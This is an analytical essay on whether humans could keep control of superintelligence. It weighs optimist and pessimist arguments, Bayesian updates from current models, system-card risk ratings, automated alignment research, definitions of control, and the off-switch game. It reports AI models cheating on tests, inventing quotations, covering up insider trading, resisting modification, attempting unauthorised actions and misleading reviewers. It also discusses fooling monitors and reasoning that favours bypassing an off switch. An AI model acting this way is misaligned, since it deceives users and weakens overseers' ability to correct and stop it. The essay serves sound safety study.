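Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good outcome from superintelligence has a value of 10 and a bad one has a value of −90, compared with 0 for not building it. Building it then has a positive expected value only if the chance of a bad outcome is below 10%. At a 5% chance, the expected value is 5. But if a test could show for certain which outcome was coming, and running it reduced the value by 1, then testing first and building only if the result was good would have an expected value of 8.5. So someone could believe that superintelligence was 95% likely to go well and still refuse to allow it until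 somebody had shown that it would.

Medicine regulators make a company test a new drug before selling it, even when most experts involved expect it to be safe. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition would apply the same rule to superintelligence. A person can support that rule without believing that humans would probably lose control, and the rule is not evidence that they would.

Garfinkel's position is a milder example of a gap between belief and action. He thought the classic arguments relied on vague concepts and simple thought experiments, and he was uncomfortable with how many people were changing careers because of them. He still wanted the field of AI safety to grow, because he found the concerns plausible and few people were working on them.

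The drug comparison works less well if no test is informative, or if waiting doesn't stop anyone else. A regulator can keep a drug off the market in its own country, and the drug's use elsewhere doesn't put people there at risk. With superintelligence, a rival that went ahead could expose everyone to the same danger. If the rival were only a year behind, a developer who stopped would gain one year, and whether stopping was worthwhile would depend on what people could learn in that time.

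## Whether today's systems tell us about superhuman ones

Priors matter more because nobody can test a superintelligence. The most capable general systems people can test today are large language models. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of human writing, and then gets further training that rewards some answers and actions over others. These models mostly do what people ask, and optimists expect superhuman systems to do the same. Pessimists think this is weak evidence, because a weak system would probably behave well whether or not human control was going to last, and because superintelligence may be reached by quite different methods.

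### Alignment by default

The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes the optimistic case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). His "default" still involves a lot of work, because he wants developers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment", but he thinks their existing tools will probably be enough.

Garriga-Alonso argues that as developers have used more and more reinforcement learning, models have become both smarter and better at following their developers' intentions. The older theory predicted the opposite, that harder training on an imperfect reward would make a system's aims worse.

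One of Garriga-Alonso's examples comes from Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems, where researchers had ChatGPT trade shares for a simulated firm. One colleague told the agent about a coming merger while warning it about insider trading, and another said that everyone was counting on the agent. It bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had reasonably guessed that its managers wanted it to make the trade and cover it up. He cites a finding that such behaviour falls to nearly 0% under strong instructions against it and rises to nearly 100% under strong encouragement. This is some evidence that the model had no hidden aim of its own. It is less reassuring about human control, because a system that breaks the law to please its boss serves one person to the detriment of everyone else.

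Clear instructions don't always work, either. A commenter on the essay cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report that a task was impossible. Another commenter complained that models lie to him every day. When he asked one for quotations from a long PDF, it invented some that looked exactly like what he wanted. Others replied that the model was filling a gap, as language models often do, and was not trying to deceive him. When Garriga-Alonso repeated the request, the model quoted from memory instead of reading the file, which he considered slight evidence against his view.

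He thinks the biggest objection is that models are still too weak to take over, so we shouldn't expect them to try. His answer is that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Nobody has seen them planning a takeover there, so he asks why they would suddenly start. But Carlsmith's employee might never have thought about robbing her company until she learned how its payment system worked. His argument also relies on the written reasoning being an accurate record of the model's thinking. Byrnes points out, in a comment on a later post, that companies keep accidentally exposing a model's reasoning to the reward process. That can train the model to write reasoning that looks good.

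Garriga-Alonso also discusses Claude 3 Opus, an older model that resisted attempts to make it harmful. He admits that this shows a lack of corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. But he expects that the model wouldn't resist being corrected towards something good. Even if he is right, a system that accepts only the corrections it approves of still makes the final decision itself.

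He is also optimistic because developers can learn from their failures, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him saying that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital. The same article quotes Jan Leike, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, saying that the company can improve its safeguards step by step along with its models. This is Agar's argument about gradual progress, now supported by several years of experience, but only with systems that people could still correct after a failure.

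### How far good behaviour should move anyone

Suppose that today's systems have a 90% chance of behaving well if control will last and a 60% chance if it will later fail. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Someone who starts out thinking control has a 50% chance of lasting can picture 1,000 worlds, with control lasting in 500 and failing in 500. Today's systems behave well in 450 of the worlds where control lasts and 300 of those where it fails. After seeing good behaviour, this person should put the chance that control will last at 450 out of 750, or 60%.

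Someone who starts with a 10% belief that humans will stay in control can picture 1,000 possible worlds, with control lasting in 100 and failing in 900. Today's systems behave well in 90 of the 100 and 540 of the 900, so seeing good behaviour raises that person's belief to 90 out of 630, or about 14%. Both people have updated their estimates, but neither has changed their mind about whether control is likely to last.

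Most of the dispute is about the 0.6. The table keeps the 0.9 fixed and shows what happens with other values.

| Chance of good behaviour now if control will later fail | Belief in lasting control, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 50% |

MIRI thinks any capable scheming AI would behave well until it could win, which suggests a value near the top of the table. Garriga-Alonso's view suggests a lower value, because he thinks a misaligned system would already have shown signs of it.

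Each additional well-behaved model adds less evidence than the first, because a few companies build the leading models by similar methods and from similar data. If five models each provided independent evidence, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, the person who started at 10% would reach about 46%. But if the first model behaves well because it imitates decent people, the other four probably do so for the same reason and add little.

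Bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour. On the original numbers, its probability is 0.1 if control will last and 0.4 if it won't, so seeing it would lower the first person's estimate that control will last from 50% to 20%, and the second's from 10% to under 3%. A pessimist who gives good behaviour a probability of 0.88 if control won't last has to give bad behaviour 0.12, and then seeing bad behaviour barely changes their estimate either, lowering it from 10% to 8.5%. It is inconsistent to dismiss all good behaviour as uninformative and then treat any bad behaviour as proof.

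Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, although he shares their pessimism about superintelligence. He says current models are nice and obedient in some settings, and mean, defiant or just weird in others. In his view, this supports the claim that future systems might be badly misaligned, but not that they will be. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should treat today's models as mixed evidence or as irrelevant.

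### Byrnes's argument that superintelligence would be ruthless

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn somewhat as the brain does, bases his pessimism on where a system's abilities come from. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that unless someone invents new alignment techniques, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefited it, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

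Byrnes starts with impressive feats, such as building innovative companies over many years or inventing a new branch of science. An AI that chose its actions at random would almost never manage either, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, where the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does the same. The other is what he calls consequentialism, where the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about.

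He thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. An AI that searches for the most effective action lacks this protection against ruthlessness. If its objective is for the human to be happy, it will try to make that as certain as possible, perhaps by drugging the human by force. If it learns that lying is bad, that lesson will turn into "getting caught is bad". His earlier post *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this reasoning will apply much more to future AIs than to today's.

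Byrnes then argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented writing, science and industry with the same brains they had in the Stone Age. He thinks language models would not do the same, because they learn what people already know but not how people open up new fields.

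To get further, the models would have to keep updating themselves on their own ideas, and they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that any such method would amount to an objective, and that after enough updates the objective would overwhelm the niceness the models had learned from human writing. In his view, either language models never reach superintelligence and another kind of AI does, or someone changes them until they work by searching for results. He expects the first, but thinks both routes lead to ruthless AI.

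### Replies to Byrnes

Most humans are not ruthless, even though they pursue goals well enough to have built a civilisation. Byrnes accepts this counterexample and thinks a safe design probably exists. But evolution produced people's social instincts by selecting among a great many versions of the brain's reward system, in conditions where kindness was an advantage. AI developers usually write the reward system themselves, and Byrnes expects them not to run a similar search because it would be extremely expensive with large models. Humans therefore show that a mind can be both capable and kind, but not that developers know how to build one.

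Some commenters doubt that imitation and consequentialism are the only two options. One suggests letting a model think for a long time, then training it on its best work. Byrnes replies that mistakes would get into the training material and build up over many rounds, making the model dumber. Another suggests a program that combines many language models with large stores of notes. Byrnes responds with the example of linear algebra, a field full of interlinked concepts. If its inventors had each worked for an hour and then passed their notes to a newcomer, nobody would have had time to understand the concepts well enough to add to them.

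These are decent reasons to think the two suggestions would fail. He rules out a third option on the general ground that, if one existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is weak support for a claim about a machine nobody yet knows how to build.

One commenter proposes that developers keep rewarding the system, throughout its later learning, for living up to a written description of good character, so that the description keeps its influence. The commenter thinks this would more likely than not produce nice AIs, but is more nervous about superintelligence. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes calls the idea interesting but thinks it would fail. He says character training works because people who write that they will be honest usually go on to be honest. If everyone who made that promise online had then lied, training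 a model on the same promise would produce a liar. The further a system moved from human writing, the less reason developers would have to expect the description to work.

Developers could instead have an older AI, which no longer changes, judge the system's behaviour. Byrnes thinks strong training would then teach the system to fool the judge, while weak training would eventually fail to correct the system.

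Another critic argues that someone who only pretended to care about his friends would eventually be found out, and that people could watch an AI far more closely than they watch one another, even looking inside it. Byrnes replies that a smart system would work out what its overseers were looking for. If they looked inside and found scheming, he expects that a new copy trained the same way would scheme too, and that penalizing the system whenever scheming was detected would teach it to hide its thoughts.

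A 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave offers a little evidence on that last point. They built a lie detector that uses a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model based on the detector's output. Lying fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso, who describes the experiment, had expected more trouble because the researchers never updated the detector to stop the model from learning to fool it. The result counts against the idea that such training always backfires, although a superintelligence would be much better at finding the detector's weaknesses.

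Byrnes gives a good reason to choose a value near the top of the table by explaining how today's models could be sincerely well behaved while their successors were not. His argument that the successors would be ruthless is less convincing. A superintelligence might keep human-like values from its early training and use them to guide what it learned later, as people do. Byrnes himself gives language models better odds. He lists improvements companies could make now, such as fixing training tasks that accidentally reward cheating, limiting the amount of reward-based training, or having experts spend hours judging each answer.

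One reader of his June post suggests that people may never build the kind of superintelligence he fears, because language models or something similar could give developers everything they want. This may be right, but it is another claim about whether superintelligence will be built.

### What Anthropic's risk ratings measure

Anthropic publishes a report on its tests, called a system card, with each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, also rated it very low and reported the company's best results so far on an automated test of behaviour. However, Anthropic's internal monitoring found the model attempting unauthorised actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. The model did this to finish a user's task,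 not to pursue an aim of its own.

Those attempts fit both sides' expectations. The rate is low, and Anthropic found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight. But the cases also show that a system with no hidden goal can work around a restriction just to complete an ordinary task. They illustrate the usefulness claim behind instrumental convergence on a very small scale, but show no sign of the catastrophic pursuit of power.

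Anthropic based its July rating of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with another model, Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic gave it the same rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique, describes similar reasoning in the card for that earlier model. The critic thinks the card was more reassuring than its evidence allowed, though not that the model was unsafe, because models can sometimes tell they are being tested and the AI judges that scored the model's behaviour were very similar to the model itself.

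The comparison makes sense for a model that resembles its predecessors, but it couldn't be used for the first superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any model the company had already assessed. A risk rating also depends on both what a system is inclined to do and what it is able to do. A model can pose very little risk because it has good intentions or because it isn't capable of much damage, and only the good intentions could carry over to a superhuman system.

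### Using today's systems to align the next ones

Present systems could also matter as tools. Like Belrose and Pope, Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help developers align the next. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

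For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed:

closed share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

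The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three tests would score about 32%, compared with 55% using an ordinary average. The researchers also hid one test from the agents and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

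For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains from selected methods also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only about 23% and 29% of the gap, so it reduced the misbehaviour without removing it.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and improve it, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck.

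In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comes closer to the optimists' plan, because a weaker system improved a stronger one. But the gap in ability was tiny, and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour.

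Monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and none of these became a reported result. In most cases the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. These are only the cases the monitors found, and the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The method needs a test for each problem, and much alignment research has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could go wrong even if the AIs doing the research weren't sabotaging it. Their research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems noticed. Developers would then release a misaligned successor, confident that it was safe. Better methods for supervising stronger systems might catch such errors,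 but the August study shows only that AI can make progress where people already know how to measure success.

### What would move both sides

A commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if reward-based training came to dominate and models were still not psychopathic. Byrnes named three results that would confuse him, though he called this weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI from scratch on rewards alone, with no imitation, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reward training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if reward training gave well-behaved models abilities that were astronomically unlikely to come from imitation.

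Garriga-Alonso bases his optimism on the absence of takeover plans in models' written reasoning, and on how easily training steers models towards good behaviour. His argument suggests that optimists should worry if models begin planning to escape correction without anyone encouraging them to, and keep doing so after developers have trained against it, because he could then no longer rely on either observation.

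Developers could take one of today's well-behaved models, train it heavily with reinforcement learning on long, unrelated projects, and see whether its good behaviour fades. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements would survive this kind of training. Byrnes's argument implies that enough of it would wear the good behaviour away, while Garriga-Alonso would expect the behaviour to last or be easy to restore. If it lasted, pessimists should put more weight on how today's systems behave. If it faded and developers couldn't restore it, optimists should put less weight on that evidence.

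A result that moved someone from 10% to 50%, as in the last row of the table, would have to be very unlikely if control was going to fail. Good behaviour would be nearly that strong as evidence if the system really could have taken over and had no reason to think anyone was watching. But nobody could run that test safely, because if the system failed it, people might already have lost control.

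## What being in control means and requires

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but we can say in advance what people would have to be able to do to control a world that contains one. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already guaranteed, and to reliably achieve them. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because they couldn't win reliably.

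Most writers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI has escaped the people supervising it. Chin and colleagues focus more on what people can still do for themselves, such as eat, find shelter and enjoy their lives. They note that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest. On their definition, people could fail to control some AI systems and still control their own future, or could lose control of their future without any AI gaining it.

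Suppose a city has a superintelligent AI run its food supply. The AI orders from farms, sets prices and directs the warehouses and lorries. The elected council keeps full legal authority over the AI, including the power to change its instructions, overrule its decisions and switch it off. Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control, and the council could fail to meet any of them while keeping all its legal powers.

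### Four conditions for control

People in control must be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances or their wishes change. The council's highest goal might be that nobody goes hungry. A lower goal might be that half the city's food comes from nearby farms, and a still lower one that Tuesday's deliveries arrive. The council can leave Tuesday's deliveries to the AI and stay in control of the higher goals, just as councils now leave deliveries to supermarkets.

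But suppose that over ten years the AI moves nearly all its orders to a few enormous farms far away, and the nearby farmers sell their land. The council then votes for local food. The AI truthfully replies that switching would leave 200,000 people short of food for two years, so the council cancels the plan. The council still had the right to set the goal, but could no longer achieve it.

People also need a working control loop, in which they find out what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and check whether it worked. The council's loop could break at any of these steps. The AI might report that only 1% of the city's shops have run out of bread, without mentioning that they are all in one district, where one shop in five has run out. The council might have accurate figures but spend two hours on a 400-page plan that nobody in the room can assess. Or it might make a good decision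 but send the order after the lorries have left.

An AI that reports to its supervisors can influence when they use their authority. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies an economic model of authority within organisations to this problem. An off switch is useful only if supervisors know when to press it, so a strategic AI's incentive to share information with them matters as well as its incentive to disable the switch.

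The third condition is enough variety of response. The law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956, holds that a system must have enough responses to counteract whatever disturbs it. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard can't keep a room warm, however good its thermostat, and neither can one that checks the temperature once a year. In the simplest version of the law, any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Someone who faces D kinds of disturbance and has R responses then can't get the number of different outcomes below

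D / R

Suppose sixty kinds of trouble, from crop disease to a port strike, can disrupt the city's food supply, and the council's own emergency staff have twelve responses. There will be at least five different outcomes. If everyone eats in only one of them, the staff can't guarantee that everyone will eat.

Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will actually do. For example, a council might own 300 emergency lorries but have a rule against using them until three days after it declares an emergency. If the shops hold only two days' food, the lorries will come too late. People can also lose some control without any AI gaining it, if AI creates more disturbances than they can handle, for example by swamping courts with fake evidence.

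Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. Suppose one part of the food AI tries to cut storage costs and another tries to cut waste. Both succeed, and the city's food reserve falls from fourteen days to two. The city can no longer survive a bad winter, though nobody decided that this should happen. Small mismatches of this kind already occur, as when an Air Canada chatbot issued discounts against company policy.

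With such a small reserve, the council's power to switch off the AI is of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If people needed a month to take over the warehouses, the food would run out before they were ready. The paper also argues that supervisors don't need to approve every action if they limit the system's permissions, monitor it automatically and test their emergency procedures. A council that stored forty days' food and practised running the warehouses every year could leave the daily work to the AI and still be able to switch it off without running out of food.

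Some social theorists doubt that anyone controls a system as complicated as a city. Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can disturb a complex system but never command it. Chin and colleagues, who discuss this work, answer that setting limits and incentives is a form of control if it reliably produces the outcomes people want.

They also say that people can already lose some control through AI far weaker than superintelligence. The definition is so broad that it would be unfair to hold the AI-run city to a standard no city meets. Councils today don't set the world price of wheat, and most couldn't feed their residents if the supermarkets closed. A fairer test is whether people can do less than before and whether they could recover what they have lost.

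### Aguirre's five properties

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful human control over an AI system as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency.

The council could have all five items on Aguirre's list and the city could still go hungry, because none of them provides food after a shutdown or stops another city's AI from buying up the grain. Aguirre's list is about control of a machine, whereas Chin and colleagues ask whether people can get what they want from the world. But if a superintelligence ran most of what people depend on, losing control of it would probably mean losing control of those things too.

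Aguirre gives three arguments that human control over a superintelligence can't have these properties. One is that control puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and that they will lose this conflict no matter what restrictions they start with. This assumes that the system has a reason to resist. Belrose and Pope would deny that a well-trained system has one. In an interview that Robert Wiblin summarises, the researcher Max Harms proposes training AI to have deference to people as its only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Some formal results address the separate question of whether a system would actually defer.

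Aguirre also argues that companies race each other and save money by delegating to AI, and that systems might copy themselves beyond anyone's reach. This is a good reason to expect weak controls, but it doesn't show that strong ones are impossible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems should have duties like those of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness about their actions, and getting informed consent for important decisions. Those duties would give people real authority if the systems kept to them. But courts can punish human advisers who breach their duties, and it is unclear what would replace that threat for a superintelligence.

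Aguirre concedes that people might in theory be able to build a superintelligence they could control. Developers would have to formally verify the system, take extreme care and expand its abilities gradually, which he says would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His claim that superintelligence would be "fundamentally uncontrollable" is therefore more convincing for systems built roughly as they are now than for every possible superintelligence.

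### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's remaining argument applies even to a perfectly aligned system. He thinks the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought between humans and the AI would make control impossible or meaningless. He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her fast-growing company.

If the company runs 50 times faster than she does, a company year lasts about 7.3 of her days. Nearly 17 days pass at the company while she sleeps for eight hours. If she works eight hours every day, she has about 58 working hours in each company year. If she needs half an hour to understand each decision, she can consider about 117 in that time, so a company that makes 10,000 important decisions a year has to make almost 99% of them without her.

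She can lose control even if her staff are loyal. If a project needs five approvals in a row and she gives one a day, it waits 250 company days. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the company develops well-meaning ways to bypass her so that it can run at its own speed. Clark, who works at Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive". If the company ran 1,000 times as fast as she does, its year would last less than nine of her hours.

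One reply is that company directors already work like this. A part-time director might spend seven days a year on a company and still help to dismiss its chief executive. Directors can do this because they make only a few large decisions and rely on auditors, courts and journalists who work as fast as the company does. So a large difference in speed prevents people from supervising the details, but not from choosing a direction and replacing managers who don't follow it. With a superintelligence, however, the auditors would probably have to be AI systems too, and people would need a reason to trust them.

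A difference in understanding is harder to deal with than a difference in speed. *High level hopes for AI alignment* repeats an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Giving the child more time wouldn't help much, because she doesn't know enough to judge the candidates' answers.

People could also slow the AI down. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* recommends hard caps on computation, partly to prevent AI from operating too quickly. Aguirre told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that a system that must keep returning for feedback runs at human speed. That makes it easier to control but much less useful. Greenberg gave the example of an AI told to make money overnight, which might take 20,000 actions before its owner wakes up. Checking them at ten seconds each would take more than 55 hours.

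*AI alignment via slow substrates* provides a little experimental evidence on how much being slow matters. Language models played worse as the speed gap grew. But this result may overstate the effect of slowness, because the models hadn't been trained to play at those speeds and could probably do better with practice. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of a gap in understanding.

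### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

Aguirre says superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what AI gaining power would actually take away from people. He separates three kinds of loss:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, where having power over someone means being able to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach works for their benefit.
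- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

In the city, the AI could dominate residents by threatening to withhold food from districts that voted the wrong way. If it simply sent the harvest elsewhere, it would incapacitate the residents without giving anyone an order. If everyone ate well but no vote could change how the AI used the land, the residents would be disenfranchised on a small scale.

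Of the three, disenfranchisement is the closest to loss of control as defined here, and even a friendly AI could cause it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that people are also unsafe when they are in charge, and concludes that the control problem has no desirable solution. That sets a very high standard. People make dangerous mistakes under every human government, yet most still want a vote.

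Bales considers whether one party's gain in power always means another's loss. It does for some kinds of power, since two people can't both be mayor. But an AI that built solar panels in an empty desert would gain energy without taking any from people. Barnett argues that people could even end up richer. Even then, with a small share of the world's resources, they would probably lose any dispute that depended on relative strength, such as who gets to use a river.

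How much people lose also depends on how much the AI wants. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models a world in which the strong take what they want from the weak. If a person in this world switches on an AI stronger than themselves, they lose everything when the AI wants more than the combined resources of that person and everyone else who is no stronger, and certain other conditions hold. An AI that wants less might leave the person something.

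Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in several ways by gaining power, but that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require it to gain an extreme amount. He considers the argument that this will happen speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. Assuming that superintelligence exists makes it more plausible that AI could gain that much power, but not that it would want to or that people would let it.

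### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that could kill without a person making the decision. *Meaningful human control*, an encyclopedia entry, describes it as a requirement that artificial systems not make morally consequential decisions without appropriate control by responsible humans. Countries negotiating at the United Nations use the phrase regularly, but Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that people often consider it vague and impractical.

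The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave meaningful control a more exact meaning in 2018. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Their tracing condition requires that people be able to trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own responsibility for its effects. Liu and Xu (2025) similarly say that meaningful control combines understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility.

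If a flood hit the city, a food AI that satisfied the tracking condition would send supplies to the hospital first, even if that cost more. Nobody would have to approve each lorry, so even a system much faster than people could satisfy this condition. To satisfy the tracing condition, at least one person would have to understand how the AI set its priorities and be able to answer for the results. That would be difficult with a superintelligence, and a councillor who signed a plan she couldn't understand wouldn't be in control, even if she could be blamed for the results.

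Tracking alone isn't enough for human control either, because a superintelligence could respond perfectly to people's moral reasons and still refuse to let them switch it off.

### A checklist

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1984 that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever state in B's normal range A wants. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* uses his definition, which works well for control of a system. It doesn't cover whether A can reach any goal beyond B, or how many people have a say in what A wants. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would satisfy it. As Nguyen (2026) writes in *Who May Command?*, "Human control is not the same as human freedom." Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats extreme concentration of power as a problem to prepare for before aligned superintelligence arrives, and preventing it is partly a political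 problem.

Control also requires being able to act in time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticizes writers for often failing to distinguish control from oversight. A council that investigates last year's food shortage is overseeing the AI, but to control the food supply, it must be able to act before people go hungry.

The checklist has separate questions for a small group, such as a company or a government, and for people at large.

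| | Control by someone | Control by people at large |
|---|---|---|
| **Of a system: information** | Can its operators find out what it is doing without relying on its own reports? | Can the public find out what the operators told it to do? |
| **Of a system: goals** | Can the operators change its goals against its advice? | Can voters or courts change the goals the operators chose? |
| **Of a system: stopping** | Can the operators stop it before it does serious harm? | Can the people it would harm get someone to stop it? |
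| **Of the future: independence** | Could those in charge do without it for long enough to replace it? | Could everyone else still get food, power and medicine during that time? |
| **Of the future: surprises** | Do those in charge have enough responses for trouble they didn't plan for? | Would those responses protect everyone? |
| **Of the future: direction** | Can those in charge choose a new direction for society and reach it? | Can people replace those in charge and choose a different one? |

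The city could answer several of these questions with drills. Inspectors could count the stock in randomly chosen warehouses, and staff could run the food supply for a month with the AI switched off. A newly elected council could order a change that the AI had advised against and check whether the deliveries changed. But a superintelligence that wanted to keep people's trust could help them pass every drill. The answers would be reliable only if people could do these things even if the AI was trying to stop them.

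## Whether a weaker party can supervise a stronger one

A superintelligence could pass the drills honestly if it wanted people to be able to correct it. Even if it didn't, people might keep control if they could judge its work well enough to catch its mistakes and train them away. Researchers have proved theorems that bear on both ideas, but each theorem rests on assumptions that a superintelligence might not satisfy. People sometimes cite these theorems, despite that limitation, as proof that control is possible or that it is hopeless.

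### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy for dangerous machines is to keep them unsure what people want, and he helped to develop a mathematical version of it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a particular human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for her. It can switch itself off, act at once and bypass her off switch, or tell her its plan and wait, which leaves her free to press the switch.

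Call the value of the action to her u, which is negative if the action would harm her, and say that switching off is worth 0. If she is rational, she allows the action when u is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. A robot that waits therefore gets u in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so deferring to her is worth

E[max(u, 0)]

where E means the average over all the cases, weighted by their probabilities. A robot that doesn't ask can do no better than max(E[u], 0), because it has to choose between acting and switching off before it knows which case it is in. In every case, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0, so

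E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either way.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. (These numbers are invented.) Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human will press it only to prevent harm to herself, which the robot also aims to avoid.

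Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if e, her error rate, is below one third. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. At 99.9%, the limit is about 0.2%. In these last two cases, nearly all of the loss from her errors comes from good plans she would mistakenly block.

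Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this problem. They give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error generously assumes that a person errs mostly when little is at stake. People judging a plan too complicated to follow could err however much was at stake.

People supervising a superintelligence might be in the toddler's position. If it is very sure of its plans, and people misjudge one plan in fifty, the calculation that led the robot to defer now favors going ahead. People then lose control, and whether the result is good or bad depends on whether the superintelligence's confidence is justified, which they may be unable to tell in advance.

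Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes this objection with an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. By the assistant's estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking without asking is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable owner first is worth 40.5. Because the gain from asking is so small, the assistant should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misleads it. Neth points out that developers wanted such an assistant to be uncertain because they couldn't write down exactly what people want. But whether an uncertain assistant defers depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, and those are presumably just as hard to get right.

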